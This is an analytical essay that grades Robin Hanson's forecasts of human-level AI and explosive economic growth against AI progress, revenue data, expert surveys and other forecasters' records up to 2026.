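We can work out what Hanson's dates imply about future growth. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he suggested watching for when computers and software earn as much as human workers. For simplicity, we treat this as half of world income. If AI's share is now *s* and doubles every *d* years, it reaches half after *d* × log₂(0.5/*s*) years. From a share of 0.08%, that takes about 9.2 doublings.

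| Time for the share to double | Year it reaches half of world income |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2036 |
| 3 years | 2054 |
| 5 years | 2073 |
| 13.4 years | 2150 |

A date of 2150 would therefore fit a share that doubles about every thirteen years, but the share has recently doubled about twice in one year. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues more generally that very long forecasts now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that people who expect such a slowdown should have to explain why.

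Revenue growth could slow dramatically, because small companies can grow at rates that large ones can't sustain. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. If its growth rate kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter. Two quarters are too few to establish such a trend, but the slowdown is a reason not to assume last year's growth will continue.

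The measure could also understate AI's importance. Suppose people earn $50 billion a year from translation, and then AI does all of it for $500 million. AI's income rises by only a hundredth of what the translators lose. If competition keeps AI cheap, it could do much of the world's mental work while receiving little of the world's income. So although a high share would be strong evidence that AI is replacing people, a low share is weaker evidence that it isn't.

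In December 2025, Patel used much the same test as Hanson. Patel argued that if AI were at human level, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Patel put AI companies' revenue 10,000 times below those earnings. Lee's figures for 2025 suggest a gap closer to 1,000 or 2,000 times, and by July 2026 it was a few hundred. Patel has since changed position, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's speed in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

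### Will human-level AI take more than thirty years?

Hanson's thirty-year forecast remains open until the early 2050s and roughly fits his median date. If human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2150 and were equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance within the first thirty years would be about 15%. Hanson expected many small steps, so his figure was probably lower. He wrote that he would be happy to bet on the forecast.

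Most current forecasts give him worse odds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Those dates give Hanson's forecast a little less than an even chance. The chance would be lower still under the definition Return gave him, which required only a machine that could match most people. The panel also answered in April and May, before the results in mathematics that changed Patel's mind.

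Some well-informed people expect a longer wait than Patel does, though a much shorter one than Hanson does. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in ability, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). If Ord is right, Hanson's forecast could still come true, but human-level AI arriving in fifteen or twenty years would refute it.

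Hanson's post *Robots took most jobs insurance* describes a way to get a running estimate from investors of the chance that machines will suddenly take most jobs. It would split a fund of stocks, bonds and property into two kinds of share. The first pays out only if the event happens by a set date, and the second only if it doesn't. The event could be defined, for example, as the proportion of people in the workforce falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. If a $100 holding splits into shares worth $3 and $97, investors are giving the event roughly a 3% chance. Workers could buy the first kind as insurance. Hanson was "pretty sure" that most investors still saw the risk as remote, but this is hard to check without such a market.

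### Could the economy then double every few months?

Hanson expects slow change before human-level AI and extremely fast change after it. He wrote for Return that once such AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the world would change more in five years than it has in the last three hundred.

He starts from the claim that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. Suppose one costs $10 million and produces $10 million of goods every three months. If those goods were everything needed to build and run a second factory, there would be two factories after three months, four after six and sixteen after a year. This can't happen today because factories need people, and the human population takes decades to double. That limit would disappear if factories could also make their own workers, in the form of AI and the machines it runs. An economy that doubled every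 three months would be growing sixty times faster than today's.

The argument depends on factories being able to make everything they need. Mines, ports and power lines take much longer to pay for themselves than factories do. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article, the economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks that machines have not taken over hold back the rest, however fast the automated ones improve. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of these weak links. That would be remarkable, since US income per person grew by about 2% a year over the previous 150 years, but it is far below the 1,500% a year that doubling every three months requires.

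Other economists differ on how soon growth might speed up. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports a warning from Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion in growth within three years.

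None of this tests Hanson's forecast, which applies only once human-level AI is as cheap as human labor. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore not evidence against it. Rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is not evidence for it either, because people still build and run the factories. *AI risk again* allows roughly ten years for the transition, so the forecast would be wrong if the world economy still took years to double a decade after cheap human-level AI arrived.

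## How do Hanson and his defenders explain the misses?

Hanson and his defenders give five main arguments that AI's progress counts less against his forecasts than it seems to. The best is that he expected progress to be gradual, and so far it has been. But gradual progress can be fast, so this doesn't support his forecast that human-level AI is probably a century or more away.

An explanation deserves more weight if Hanson gave it before the event, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. It should also be possible to name a result that would count against it.

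| Explanation | Who gives it | Given before the event? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only economic effect was the measure | Hanson | Partly, from 2014 | Huge new revenue in many kinds of work, or many large occupations automated within a few decades |
| Language models are a kind of emulation | Other writers, apparently not Hanson | No | Almost nothing, unless "emulation" keeps its original meaning |
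| The forecasts were very uncertain | Hanson and a defender | Yes, though he also argued for a narrow range | Human-level AI before the early 2050s |
| Falling population will delay AI | Hanson | No, he added it in about 2023 | Human-level AI before the population shrinks much, or innovation that continues after it does |
| Progress would be gradual | Hanson and several defenders | Yes, in 2008 | One AI project suddenly leaving all the others far behind |

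### Was economic effect always the measure?

Well before language models, Hanson was already arguing that people should judge AI by its effect on the economy and not by its demonstrations.

In *This Time Isn't Different* (November 2014), Hanson explained how machines could improve enormously while jobs disappeared slowly. Some jobs may need machines many times more capable than others do. If each tenth of all jobs needed machines ten times as capable as the tenth before it, and machines became ten times as capable every decade, they would improve by 26% a year but still need a century to take over every job.

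This argument depends on machines improving at a steady pace. If they began to improve twice as fast, the century would shrink to fifty years. The argument also depends on jobs being spread evenly across levels of required ability, which Hanson assumed but did not measure. If many jobs need about the same ability, machines could take them over at almost the same time.

In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, Hanson compared deep learning to an invention that improves only the largest pipes. Such an invention makes for vivid demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in the many small ones. He thought most firms that wanted advanced machine learning would likewise gain more from simple statistics and cleaner data.

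He also said that in a real revolution, firms would earn huge new revenue from the technology in many kinds of work, and stock prices in the field would rise much faster than they had. He did not think self-driving vehicles would be enough, even if they replaced most drivers within a few decades, because automation had displaced jobs at that rate before. Another ten occupations as large as driving would have to disappear in the same period for the change to be clearly outside the historical range.

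Hanson set economic tests in advance, as he did with his 2014 bets. The results are mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly, but AI has not displaced most of the workers in any occupation as large as driving.

However, Hanson measured AI progress by machines' abilities as well as their economic effect, so a slow economic effect can't excuse a forecast that got ability wrong. His estimate of two to four centuries came from a poll about machines' abilities. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he suggested asking experts which problems machines could handle, so that the world would know when to start preparing. He also said he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance.

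### Why might growth lag behind ability?

Some economists now expect slow economic growth even if AI advances quickly. Moll and Imas, who think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags".

They recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then guessing its growth rate. To become twice as rich in that time, a country must grow 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would become ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

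A made-up example shows how drastic automation can still produce only modest growth. Half of a country's workers write software and half are nurses, and people want the two services in fixed proportions. AI then takes over all the software work at almost no cost. If every programmer retrains as a nurse, the country can have twice as much of both services, but output can't grow further until machines can nurse. Doubling output over 15 years is growth of only 4.7% a year, even though AI has automated half of all work.

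Moll and Imas acknowledge that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove the main limit on output. But they think this would require five things at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Buyers exist for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
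- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 8%. They probably aren't independent, since AI that automates research would also help automate other work, so the real chance would be higher than 8%.

Early evidence from Denmark fits a delay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects?* combines surveys from late 2023 and 2024 with employment records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and many ran their own, but chatbots had no significant effect on earnings. The surveys came too early to test today's agents, which can complete long tasks by themselves.

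Moll has bet money on slow growth, on terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho will lose $240,000 if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Three people on the other side, including the philosopher William MacAskill, will lose $60,000 if it doesn't. At those stakes, both sides break even on average if the chance of such a year is 20%. Moll could still win if he underestimates growth by a smaller amount. For example, he would win after several years of 12% growth, which is far above what he expects.

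The economists' agreement gives Hanson only limited support, because people's views on this question seem to depend mostly on their prior beliefs. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%. The organizers then shared each side's arguments and rewarded participants for predicting the other side's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5%, and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning the opposing arguments and came no closer to agreement.

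Even if Moll and Imas are right, their argument supports only Hanson's forecast of slow economic change. He also expected machines to take centuries to reach human-level abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the explosion in ability that Moll and Imas accept.

### Are language models a kind of emulation?

If language models count as emulations, Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first looks much better. Ozyrus (2023), in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, argued that agents built from language models are in effect ems, though Hanson had not anticipated transformers, the type of neural network behind them. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes the more limited claim that language models are "computational models of humans", because developers train them to respond much as people would. It proposes using them to simulate people in economic experiments.

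Before language models became prominent, the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, made the related argument that ems and other advanced AI would differ only modestly in practice, because people would choose unusually robot-like humans to copy (*Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Bet On It). If he is right, ems would resemble other AI, but that wouldn't make other AI a kind of emulation.

Hanson does not seem to accept the argument. In his answer for Return, he treated emulation and AI based on language models as rivals and asked which would reach human level first. His later interview with The Cognitive Revolution included a segment on "comparing and contrasting" the two, which also suggests that he considered them different.

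| Feature of ems | Does it apply to language models? |
|---|---|
| Train one worker, then copy it many times | Yes |
| Get human abilities without a full theory of the mind | Largely, by learning from human writing |
| Scan a particular person's brain | No |
| Keep that person's memories and sense of identity | No |
| Reproduce the internal causes of a brain's behavior | No, though there may be some similarities |

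The most important similarity between ems and language models is that both can be copied. On the website for his book, Hanson described training one em to do a job and then copying it a million times to get an army of workers. Developers already do something like this with language models. If a model costs $10 million to train for a job and a million copies run at once, training costs $10 per copy. In a human profession, each new member has to be trained separately. So parts of *The Age of Em* may be a useful guide to an economy that runs on language models, even if nobody ever builds an em.

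The largest difference is that an em continues a particular person's mind, while a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and continues none of their minds. In a talk about the book, Hanson said people would have to convince a new em that it was the emulation, because its last memory would be of being the human.

The similarity in training weakens Hanson's case for emulation. His case assumed that, without emulation, engineers would have to understand intelligence well enough to design it. They have reproduced many human abilities in language models without that understanding, and without scanning brains or modeling brain cells.

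Hanson also defined an em as an emulation of a scanned brain long before language models existed. If learning from human writing counted as emulation, almost any successful AI could have confirmed his forecast, since most would learn something from people. Under his original definition, the forecast can be wrong, and the evidence so far strongly suggests that it is.

### Does wide uncertainty excuse a miss?

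In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a June 2023 post on LessWrong, the blogger 1a3orn compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since their debate. 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky looked far more accurate on whether emulation or other AI would come first. But both had given very broad ranges of dates, and Hanson had considered emulation only marginally more likely to come first, so 1a3orn called the result a "small update" in Yudkowsky's favor.

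That is reasonable if Hanson was close to even odds in 2008. Suppose he gave emulation a 55% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 20%. That leaves other AI with a 45% chance from Hanson and 80% from Yudkowsky. If other AI does come first, an onlooker's odds should shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of only about 1.8.

Hanson also expressed doubt about his scenario before the rise of language models. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview about *The Age of Em*, Fitch noted that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. A forecaster could give those odds and still expect most of the book to come true. If a book makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 0.08%.

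A forecaster who thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time over 300 years gives each decade a chance of about 3.3%. If it arrives in the 2030s, the forecaster won't have ruled that out, but someone who gave the 2030s a 30% chance will have given the correct decade nine times the probability. A wide range of dates protects a forecaster from being flatly wrong, but it earns little credit whatever happens.

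Hanson did not always claim a wide range. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that with very smooth progress, human-level AI would take "10% less or 10% more" time than expected. For an expected wait of 200 years, that is a range of 180 to 220 years. He was describing an extreme case, but he also said he was confident that human-level AI was not close. A defender who excuses early progress by citing wide uncertainty can't also keep Hanson's argument that an early arrival is very unlikely.

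A new forecast date from Hanson would help. In 2026 a reader commented on Overcoming Bias that Hanson seemed to have changed his mind about AI, and asked why. The only direct reply was that the post contained nothing about timescales.

### Will a falling population delay AI?

Hanson has also given a new reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, an Overcoming Bias post apparently written in late 2023, he argued that falling birth rates will eventually bring innovation almost to a halt.

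Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. World population may peak in about thirty years and then decline, and he expects the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then nearly stop until well after birth rates recovered, perhaps many centuries later. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing workers if it arrived in time.

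Hanson estimates how much innovation is left by imagining that the economy grows normally for thirty years and then shrinks forever. An economy that halves every *H* years produces a finite total, even if it runs forever. He asks how many years, *T*, a normally growing economy would need to produce the same total. If that economy doubles every *D* years, its total after *T* years is proportional to *D* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1), while the shrinking economy's total is proportional to *H*. Setting these equal gives *T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

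Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years. If the economy halves every 60 years, *T* is about 43 years, and adding the first 30 years gives 73.

| Children per woman | Years for population to halve | Innovation left, in years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |

The last column shows an amount of innovation, not a date for the pause. In the middle case, the world would eventually see about as much innovation as it would have seen by 2097 if growth had continued. Hanson thought reaching human-level AI with that much innovation would be "quite a challenge".

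This range probably explains the "60-90 years" in the title that The Cognitive Revolution gave to part of its interview. The preceding part is about a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, and the estimate in the post is "sixty to ninety more years worth of innovation". So Hanson was probably discussing a deadline that AI might miss, not forecasting that AI would arrive by then.

Hanson did not include the population argument in the forecasts he made between 2008 and 2020. The argument also fits poorly with his median date of about 2150. If innovation nearly stops around the end of this century, human-level AI will probably arrive either before the pause or centuries later, so 2150 becomes one of the less likely dates.

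The predicted decline in world population can't explain any miss so far, because the population is still growing. It matters only if human-level AI still hasn't been built when the decline starts to have an effect, so it isn't independent evidence that AI is far away.

Economists who study growth take the mechanism seriously, but they don't agree that it must end in a pause. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* describes two studies that use similar models. In one, a shrinking population produces fewer ideas and living standards suffer. In the other, AI automates more and more of research, and growth can accelerate without limit. The outcome depends on whether machines can replace researchers before researchers become scarce.

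Hanson's assumption about the whole economy may also be a poor guide to AI, where investment has recently grown much faster than the economy. If AI research continues to attract a rising share of the world's money and talent, it could progress quickly even while overall innovation slows. One reader objected in the comments that better institutions could produce more innovation with far fewer people. Hanson replied in the post itself that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, without much success.

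### Why is gradual progress different from slow progress?

Hanson argued in 2008 that AI would improve through many contributions from many groups, without one project suddenly getting far ahead of the rest. In 2019 he supported this with evidence from other fields, telling AI Impacts that the most cited papers in every academic field receive only a small fraction of all citations, and that records of the best locomotives since about 1800 show a fairly smooth rise with few large jumps. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, looked like a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in the history of computing.

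1a3orn compared Hanson's predictions with Yudkowsky's and judged that Hanson probably did a little better overall. Hanson had written that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered much more, and roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind as smart as a person's. In 2012 an image-recognition program called AlexNet started the deep learning boom, largely because graphics chips let its builders train a much bigger network than before.

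Hanson also expected AI designs to become more alike, which would let an improvement spread across the field. That happened too, as most developers adopted transformers. But some readers disputed how much this supports his view. Developers still train most new models from scratch, and they can't easily combine what two separately trained language models have learned.

Hanson's worst prediction in the comparison was about Cyc, a database of facts entered by people. He considered it promising because he thought AI mainly lacked knowledge. Language models have since surpassed Cyc without using it. He was right that an intelligent machine needs to know a great deal, but wrong to expect that people would have to enter so much of it by hand. The error matters for his dates because a computer can learn from text far faster than people can enter facts.

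Progress can be gradual, with each step small, and still be fast overall. According to 1a3orn, the computing used to train AI doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. Those 16 doublings multiplied it by about 65,000, and none of them required a sudden leap by one project.

Many people accept one forecast without the other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Paul Christiano. Christiano checked Hanson's poll in 2022 and called its predictions terrible.

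Hanson got from gradual progress to a distant date for human-level AI by also assuming that AI was still far from that level, a view he took from experienced researchers, and that the pace would stay roughly the same. If either assumption is wrong, gradual progress can still produce human-level AI soon.

In 2019 Hanson proposed testing his forecast of gradual progress by building systems with different basic designs, varying the effort put into each, and measuring how much the design mattered. Progress should stay gradual if a better design improved performance by about 10%, but one team could suddenly pull far ahead if it made a system 10 or 100 times better. Yudkowsky expected such a leap once AI became good at improving itself. AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research, so the hardest test of Hanson's forecast is still to come.

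## How does his record compare with other forecasters' records?

Hanson expected slower AI progress than almost every group of forecasters whose dates are on record. Most of those groups also underestimated the pace, though by less than he did. He was right that AI would have little effect on the wider economy by now, but so were most other forecasters, including some who expected AI itself to advance very fast.

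### How did his dates compare with AI researchers' dates?

When Hanson wrote in 2012 that de novo AI was at least a century away, other experts expected it much sooner. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

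AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using much the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three surveys. Some participants predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others predicted when machines would be able to do every occupation.

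| Survey | Researchers | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(These dates come from averaging everyone's probabilities. The middle respondent in 2016 gave somewhat earlier dates, about 2056 and 2106.)

The forecast date for tasks barely changed in six years, then came forward by 13 years in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast date for occupations was first pushed back by 28 years and then brought forward by 48.

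Hanson probably gave his median of 2150 in 2021 or 2022, so the fairest comparison is with the 2022 survey. His date was 90 years later than the researchers' date for tasks but 14 years earlier than their date for occupations. However, he was forecasting a machine that could match most people, which is an easier milestone than the survey's machine that could beat them at everything. Someone who agreed with the researchers should therefore have given Hanson's milestone an earlier date than either of theirs.

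Other forecasts have since moved to much earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets, and models based on growth in computing power, now give central estimates in the 2030s.

### Does the gap between tasks and occupations support him?

The three surveys partly support Hanson's complaint that researchers' dates are inconsistent. The two dates should roughly agree, but they were more than sixty years apart in every survey.

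Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point out that the two groups saw slightly different questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. If Hanson is right that abstract thinking makes people's dates too early, thinking about specific jobs first should produce later dates, and it may have done so here.

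Smaller changes in wording also mattered. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Half the participants gave the year by which an event would reach a set probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a set year. The first group's median answer put a 50% chance of automating every task 20 years away, while the second group's median probability did not reach 50% until 40 years. For occupations, the first group gave a 50% chance within 70 years, while the second gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

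Adamczewski also found that people quote researchers' date for tasks far more often than their date for occupations, which makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their full answers imply. Combining the answers to both questions gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is later than the date usually quoted, but still far earlier than 2150.

Researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Hanson said he was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and many AI researchers held similar views. But answers to the question he preferred, about how much of the distance to human-level ability had been covered so far, no longer supported his forecast. In 2023 they implied a median wait of only 19 years.

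### How well did researchers predict nearer events?

Nobody can yet grade forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but the surveys also asked about smaller achievements, such as writing a good high school essay. Alexander checked these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, after ChatGPT came out. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had done well, as six achievements came earlier than their median dates and six came later or were overdue.

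The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. Nine achievements came earlier than they expected, and none came later. ChatGPT could do five of the nine within about three months of the survey, but the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had already reached that level in 2019.

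Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky, because researchers may say "about six years" whenever a problem sounds hard but solvable. If the solution arrives in 2023, that answer is off by about one year when given in 2016 and about five when given in 2022, although the reasoning is the same. The data partly fit this explanation, because the median forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys. It would have moved six years later if researchers had given the same number of years both times.

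The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than when Alexander graded them. Those researchers did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066, but it did so about forty years earlier. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on a later survey, contains a similar miss. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, in about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

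### Which groups have done best recently?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The table lists his verdicts with the groups' forecast dates for human-level AI. Most of the dates come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts.

| Group | Todd's verdict on recent forecasts | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
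| General public | Far too slow | – |
| Superforecasters | Far too slow | 25% chance by the late 2040s (given in 2022) |
| AI experts | Too slow, but better | 50% chance by 2047 (given in 2023) |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | Within two to five years (given in early 2025) |
| Hanson | Not scored | 50% chance by about 2150 (given in 2021 or 2022) |

Hanson made no forecasts on the measures Todd used, so he has no score. But his date for human-level AI implies slower progress than even the superforecasters expected, who were among the least accurate forecasters. His forecast differs most from those of the company leaders, whom people often accuse of hype. Todd found that events the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

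Todd himself greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says one reason he was wrong was that progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Forecasts based on a pace between the old one and the new one were too low.

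Hanson relied on the older record much more heavily than Todd did, an approach that often works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. AI has changed faster, so the rules are less useful there, and a forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend.

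Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median participant in one survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Participants' forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. These forecasts covered only one year, and much of the unexpected progress in mathematics came the following year.

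Most forecasters, including Hanson, expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026, and Todd thinks they were right. Hanson deserves credit for this, but it does little to distinguish him from other forecasters, because people who expected human-level AI within a decade or two often made the same prediction.

### Was Yudkowsky closer on the pace of progress?

Hanson's record is probably worse than Yudkowsky's, although there are few predictions that anyone can score. Their dates did not differ much in their 2008 debate, when both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. By 2022, Yudkowsky had written that his behavior seemed to imply a median "well before 2050", while Hanson's median was about a century later. Rapid progress since then fits Yudkowsky's date much better.

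Yudkowsky has said, "I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". The blogger Jotto999 (2022) objected to such claims in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a LessWrong post. Jotto999 argued that a real track record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck, each made in advance, with a probability attached, and clear enough that everyone can agree on the outcome. Without these requirements, a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession but never says when can take credit every time the market falls. Yudkowsky had declined to name years, partly because he feared putting numbers on his intuitions would make them worse.

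Yudkowsky mocked forecasters on Metaculus for moving their dates for AI earlier, and asked what their forecast would look like in three years. When it moved sharply earlier again a month later, he counted this as a successful prediction. In the comments, Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that the forecast often swung by five years in either direction, so it was very likely to move that much earlier within three years anyway. The forecast later went from 2036 to 2043 in about two months.

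Christiano thought Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 had held up better than Hanson's, and called Hanson's timelines "particularly crazy". Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, agreed that Yudkowsky now looked closer to the truth on timing, but noted that most of the claims were about things that had not happened yet.

Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts were much worse. In 1999 he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, and in 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a June 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that reading old papers and mailing lists left its author thinking Yudkowsky's record was worse than expected.

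Both men started out expecting AI too early, Hanson in 1983 and Yudkowsky around 2000. Hanson concluded that impressive demonstrations mean little, and he kept that view through a boom in which they proved very significant. Yudkowsky kept expecting AI fairly soon, and his record looks better now, but the same would be true of anyone who had always expected AI soon, because AI is now closer.

Yudkowsky made one precise bet with Christiano, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which should double an onlooker's odds for Yudkowsky over Christiano on that question. This is good evidence for comparing the two of them, but Hanson was not part of the bet.

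### Did anyone expect fast progress and get the details right?

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that described AI's progress year by year. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo expected models that cost more than $100 million to train to earn that money back in 2023, and by the end of that year OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year. Hanson, forecasting at roughly the same time as Kokotajlo, bet that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion and thought the boom was past its peak. Kokotajlo also correctly expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

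His wrong predictions were mostly about society and industry. He expected a flood of AI propaganda that would push political groups onto separate versions of the internet, and he thought companies would build new chip factories faster than they did. He also thought developers would create agents by training language models to play games, but they mostly used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. He told Collier he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

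Kokotajlo's story included no boost to economic growth from AI by 2026. Hanson made the same correct forecast but expected far less from the technology, so the lack of a boost is not evidence for Hanson's view of AI over Kokotajlo's.

His next scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

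### How far can anyone rank these forecasters?

Hanson's record is only roughly comparable with other forecasters' records, because they answered different questions. For example, the main Metaculus question requires an AI that can handle some robotics, but not one that can manage long projects or make new scientific discoveries. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet the question's criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The gap between a Metaculus date in the 2030s and Hanson's date of 2150 is therefore partly due to the different questions, not just different levels of optimism.

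Each person has also made too few dated forecasts to allow a good comparison. By Jotto999's standards, Hanson has a better claim to a track record than Yudkowsky, because he offered clear bets at stated odds, won the two that people accepted in 2014 and lost the one on revenue from language models. But three results are not enough to measure anyone's skill, and none directly tested when human-level AI would arrive. Even in the 2022 tournament, which had many more questions, the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant.

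The comparison is less fair because some forecasters are well known partly for having been right. Suppose 200 people each write a detailed story about the next five years, and each has a 2% chance of getting most of it right by luck. About four will succeed, and readers will remember only those four. Kokotajlo's success is probably not just luck, because he explained why each step should follow from the one before, but people are interviewing him about his essay partly because it turned out well. Selection can also make a record look worse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges that the way its examples were chosen matters for judging how representative they are.

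These problems make it hard to say who was second best or by how much. They matter less for judging Hanson's dates, because most other forecasters' medians were at least several decades earlier than his, and AI has advanced faster than even most of those forecasters expected.
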